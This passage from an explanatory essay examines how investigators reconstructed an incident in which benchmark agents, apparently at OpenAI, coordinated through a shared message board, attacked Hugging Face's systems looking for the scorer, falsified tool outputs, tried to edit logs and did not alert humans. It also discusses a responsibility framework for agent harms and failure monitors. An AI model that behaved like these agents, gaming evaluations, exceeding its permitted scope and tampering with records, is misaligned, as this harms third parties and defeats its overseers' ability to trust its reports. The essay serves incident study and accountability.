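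OpenAI also invited outside investigators. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but the agents found a way to leave messages in shared software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

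METR worked mainly from two records:

| Record | Size | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | 1.2 million entries, forming over 70,000 messages and files | Some messages sent by other routes |
| Agent transcripts with full reasoning | About 1,300, often many millions of tokens each | No times for individual actions; some activity missing |

### Rebuilding a session across 1,200 agents

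The investigators linked the runs by matching each message to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it. This also let them identify the agents. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of a phase in a large project. With more complete transcripts, they learned that it was part of an agent's name and that this agent had assigned work to many others.

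OpenAI's first sets of transcripts, about 285 in total, came from searches for signs of the intrusion and contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, OpenAI selected nearly 1,200 transcripts with a simple search for any use of the main message board. The wider selection led METR to revise its account substantially, and the investigators learned only then that agents had falsified some tool calls. Investigators who select transcripts by searching for the fault they expect can easily miss a different one.

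To test whether the final set was complete, METR drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the origin of each. The agent found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely or certain author for another six. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The estimates are reasonable, though a sample of 100 leaves several percentage points of uncertainty. The test also can't detect agents that helped in the attack without posting on the board.

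The transcripts also gave no times for single actions, only approximate times for the start and end of each run. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in the output of a command, and estimated the times in between. It checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Ordinary spans would have recorded the time of each action.

No team could read all these transcripts in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free API credits. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records, and then wrote well over a thousand pages of reports on what they had found.

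The analysis agents made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR says it can't rule out deception, because the same model had taken part in the attack. It checked what it could by hand but had to rely substantially on the analysis agents.

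The share of agents counted as interested in tampering with their transcripts also depended on the criteria. Under a strict definition, at least 20% showed a clear interest, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

### When the agents can alter the record

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that an agent had falsified. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would not have exposed this, because the result was already false when the recorder received it. But the transcripts also included the earlier steps that set up the deception, which helped METR find it.

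All the falsified calls that METR found were small, obvious tests. Successful large-scale tampering might leave no sign in a transcript, but METR would then also expect to find intermediate cases, and it found none. This is a good argument against widespread tampering, but a weaker one against tampering by a single skilled agent.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and considers a material change unlikely.

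In a routine repair after the outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the shared software with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. Saving a copy before the reset would have preserved the messages for the investigators.

### Why the agents joined the attack

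In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR found instead that they seemed to be looking mainly for information about the *scorer*, the program that would grade their work.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. Stolen flags would therefore have added little. But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark, and mistakenly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

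The agents' stated reasoning points in the same direction. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and marked every motive they expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
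| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60 and interest in solutions or other runs for about 30. METR notes that the two are hard to separate, since an agent might want to read other runs to learn how the scorer had treated them. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

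One coordinating agent's next actions also fit the explanation. It assigned other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. But its transcript ended shortly afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

METR's conclusion is more convincing than the July account because it explains why agents that already had their flags continued. But METR still inferred the influence from stated reasoning and the sequence of events. An investigator could test the conclusion by telling some agents that the scorer checks only the flag, then comparing how many agents in each group join the attack. METR couldn't do this with the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Replays with GPT-5.6 Sol would be only a partial substitute.

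The transcripts give clearer evidence of how the agents justified their actions. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were going beyond what was intended. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

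### Who controls an investigation

OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. OpenAI ran its own investigation with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR did not see the report from that investigation before publication or check its claims.

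Before the Hugging Face investigation, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings. The Decoder reports that METR wants these investigations to cover the motives behind the behaviour and how training produced them. A transcript can provide evidence about motives, but motives originate in training, which was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

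The Medicare portal case involved a longer delay. The access took place in June 2026, OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government received the report in September. The wait until August could mean that nobody had recorded the access, that nobody had examined the record, or that someone had read it without recognising what it showed. These problems need different remedies, and the dates alone don't show which one occurred. Between August and September, OpenAI already knew of the access, but it may have needed time to confirm what had happened. To review such a delay, a regulator would need the agent's trace and the times at which staff received alerts and opened the logs.

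### Dividing responsibility among several parties

The refund dispute shows how much a trace can contribute to deciding who was responsible, and which other records the parties would need:

| Party | What the trace can show | What other records must show |
|---|---|---|
| User: the customer | The customer asked only about the delay | What the shop had told customers about its agent |
| Deployer: the shop | The refund went through without human approval | Who allowed this, and what warnings they had received |
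| Developer: the agent company | Its clean-up job dropped the condition about lost parcels | Whether the company had tested the job |
| Tool provider: the order system's supplier | The tool returned "delayed, in transit" | What the supplier had promised the tool would return |

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that companies should record such information deliberately, from design through deployment. They are concerned with harms that arise when parts that each passed their own safety review are combined. They want the record to measure each party's contribution, link that contribution to verified events and to what the party knew, and be available early enough for someone to stop the agent.

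Their measure of a party's causal contribution is

$$\kappa(p, \omega, \tau) = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}]$$

Here $\omega$ is the harm, $\tau$ is the course of events, and $\tau_{-p}$ is the same course with party $p$'s relevant decisions removed or neutralised. Hu and colleagues call this a theoretical anchor that investigators can approximate, for instance with replays.

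A party's contribution to a harm counts towards its responsibility only if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated the harm, so a company can't escape responsibility by failing to test or document its product. Each party's share is proportional to its contribution, and any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as standards bodies or regulators, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

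Suppose replays of the refund run end in a refund 85% of the time. The investigator then changes one party's decision at a time, with these invented results:

| Decision changed | Refund rate afterwards | Contribution | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent company's clean-up job no longer merges the notes | 20% | 0.65 | Yes |
| The shop requires human approval | 5% | 0.80 | Yes |
| The supplier adds a "lost: yes/no" field | 60% | 0.25 | No |

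The supplier's share is zero because it could not have foreseen the harm. The other two shares must be in the ratio 0.65 to 0.80, but the definition doesn't fix their size. If institutions bear nothing, the agent company has 45% of the responsibility and the shop 55%. If institutions bear 27.5%, the agent company has 32.5% and the shop 40%, which fits the definition equally well. Hu and colleagues define the institutional share as whatever the other shares leave over, so requiring all shares to add up to 1 doesn't make the proportions precise, contrary to what they write.

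Changing one party at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out scoring. If either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the incident, both parties get a contribution of zero and institutions bear all the responsibility. The Shapley value would help with this too.

The shop's contribution also depends on which comparison the investigator chooses. It would be much smaller if the investigator assumed a manager who approves every refund without reading it.

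Hu and colleagues add a table of each party's responsibility for each harm along eight dimensions, including law, ethics and professional standards. People choose a weight for each dimension, and the weighted sum gives a party's overall share. But changing the weights can change the ratio between two parties' shares, while under the earlier rule that ratio depends only on causal contribution and foreseeability, so the two rules agree only in special cases.

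Their experiments test a narrower claim, that software can detect early in a run when the run is likely to fail. They trained monitors on traces from four benchmarks, and these did much better than chance and than a language model without that training. In runs on websites, one warning state was a search that didn't match the task, which had a risk score of 0.51 and typically came about a quarter of the way through the run. Another was switching to an outside search engine, which had a score of 0.43 and typically came about 40% of the way through.

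They attribute the first state to the developer of the search skill, for not specifying its limits, and the second to the platform operator, for not restricting where the agent could go. The risk scores show that runs in these states often fail, but they don't establish either claim, because nobody tested whether changing the developer's or operator's decision would have reduced failures. A monitor like this could still help someone stop a run in time without knowing who is to blame.

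Hu and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that detailed records are expensive and favour large companies. They reply that lack of trust is what holds agents back, citing research on the adoption of self-driving cars. This doesn't address the advantage for large companies. The second objection is that people with different values will never agree on the weights. They reply that written weights at least make the disagreement visible. This answer is better, and it would apply equally to a contract that lists each party's duties without numbers.

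Hu and colleagues go too far in claiming that explicit provenance is the only viable basis for responsibility, since OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in the Hugging Face attack before anyone had published a causal score. Their proposal to list in advance which party develops or maintains each component is easier to defend, because an investigator could use the list to trace a tool named in a span to the company behind it. They also want every party to document its obligations before deployment, though courts would still decide liability under existing law. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which they discuss, never took effect because the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

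The Hugging Face attack shows why investigators need separate evidence for what contributed to an incident and what people could have foreseen. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark therefore probably contributed to the attack, but its flaws were unintentional, and its creators may have had little reason to expect an attack on another company. OpenAI chose the models, ran the test environment and had seen agents misuse shared software weeks earlier. The transcripts help show how the impossible tasks affected the agents, but investigators need alerts, tickets and internal messages to establish what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen.
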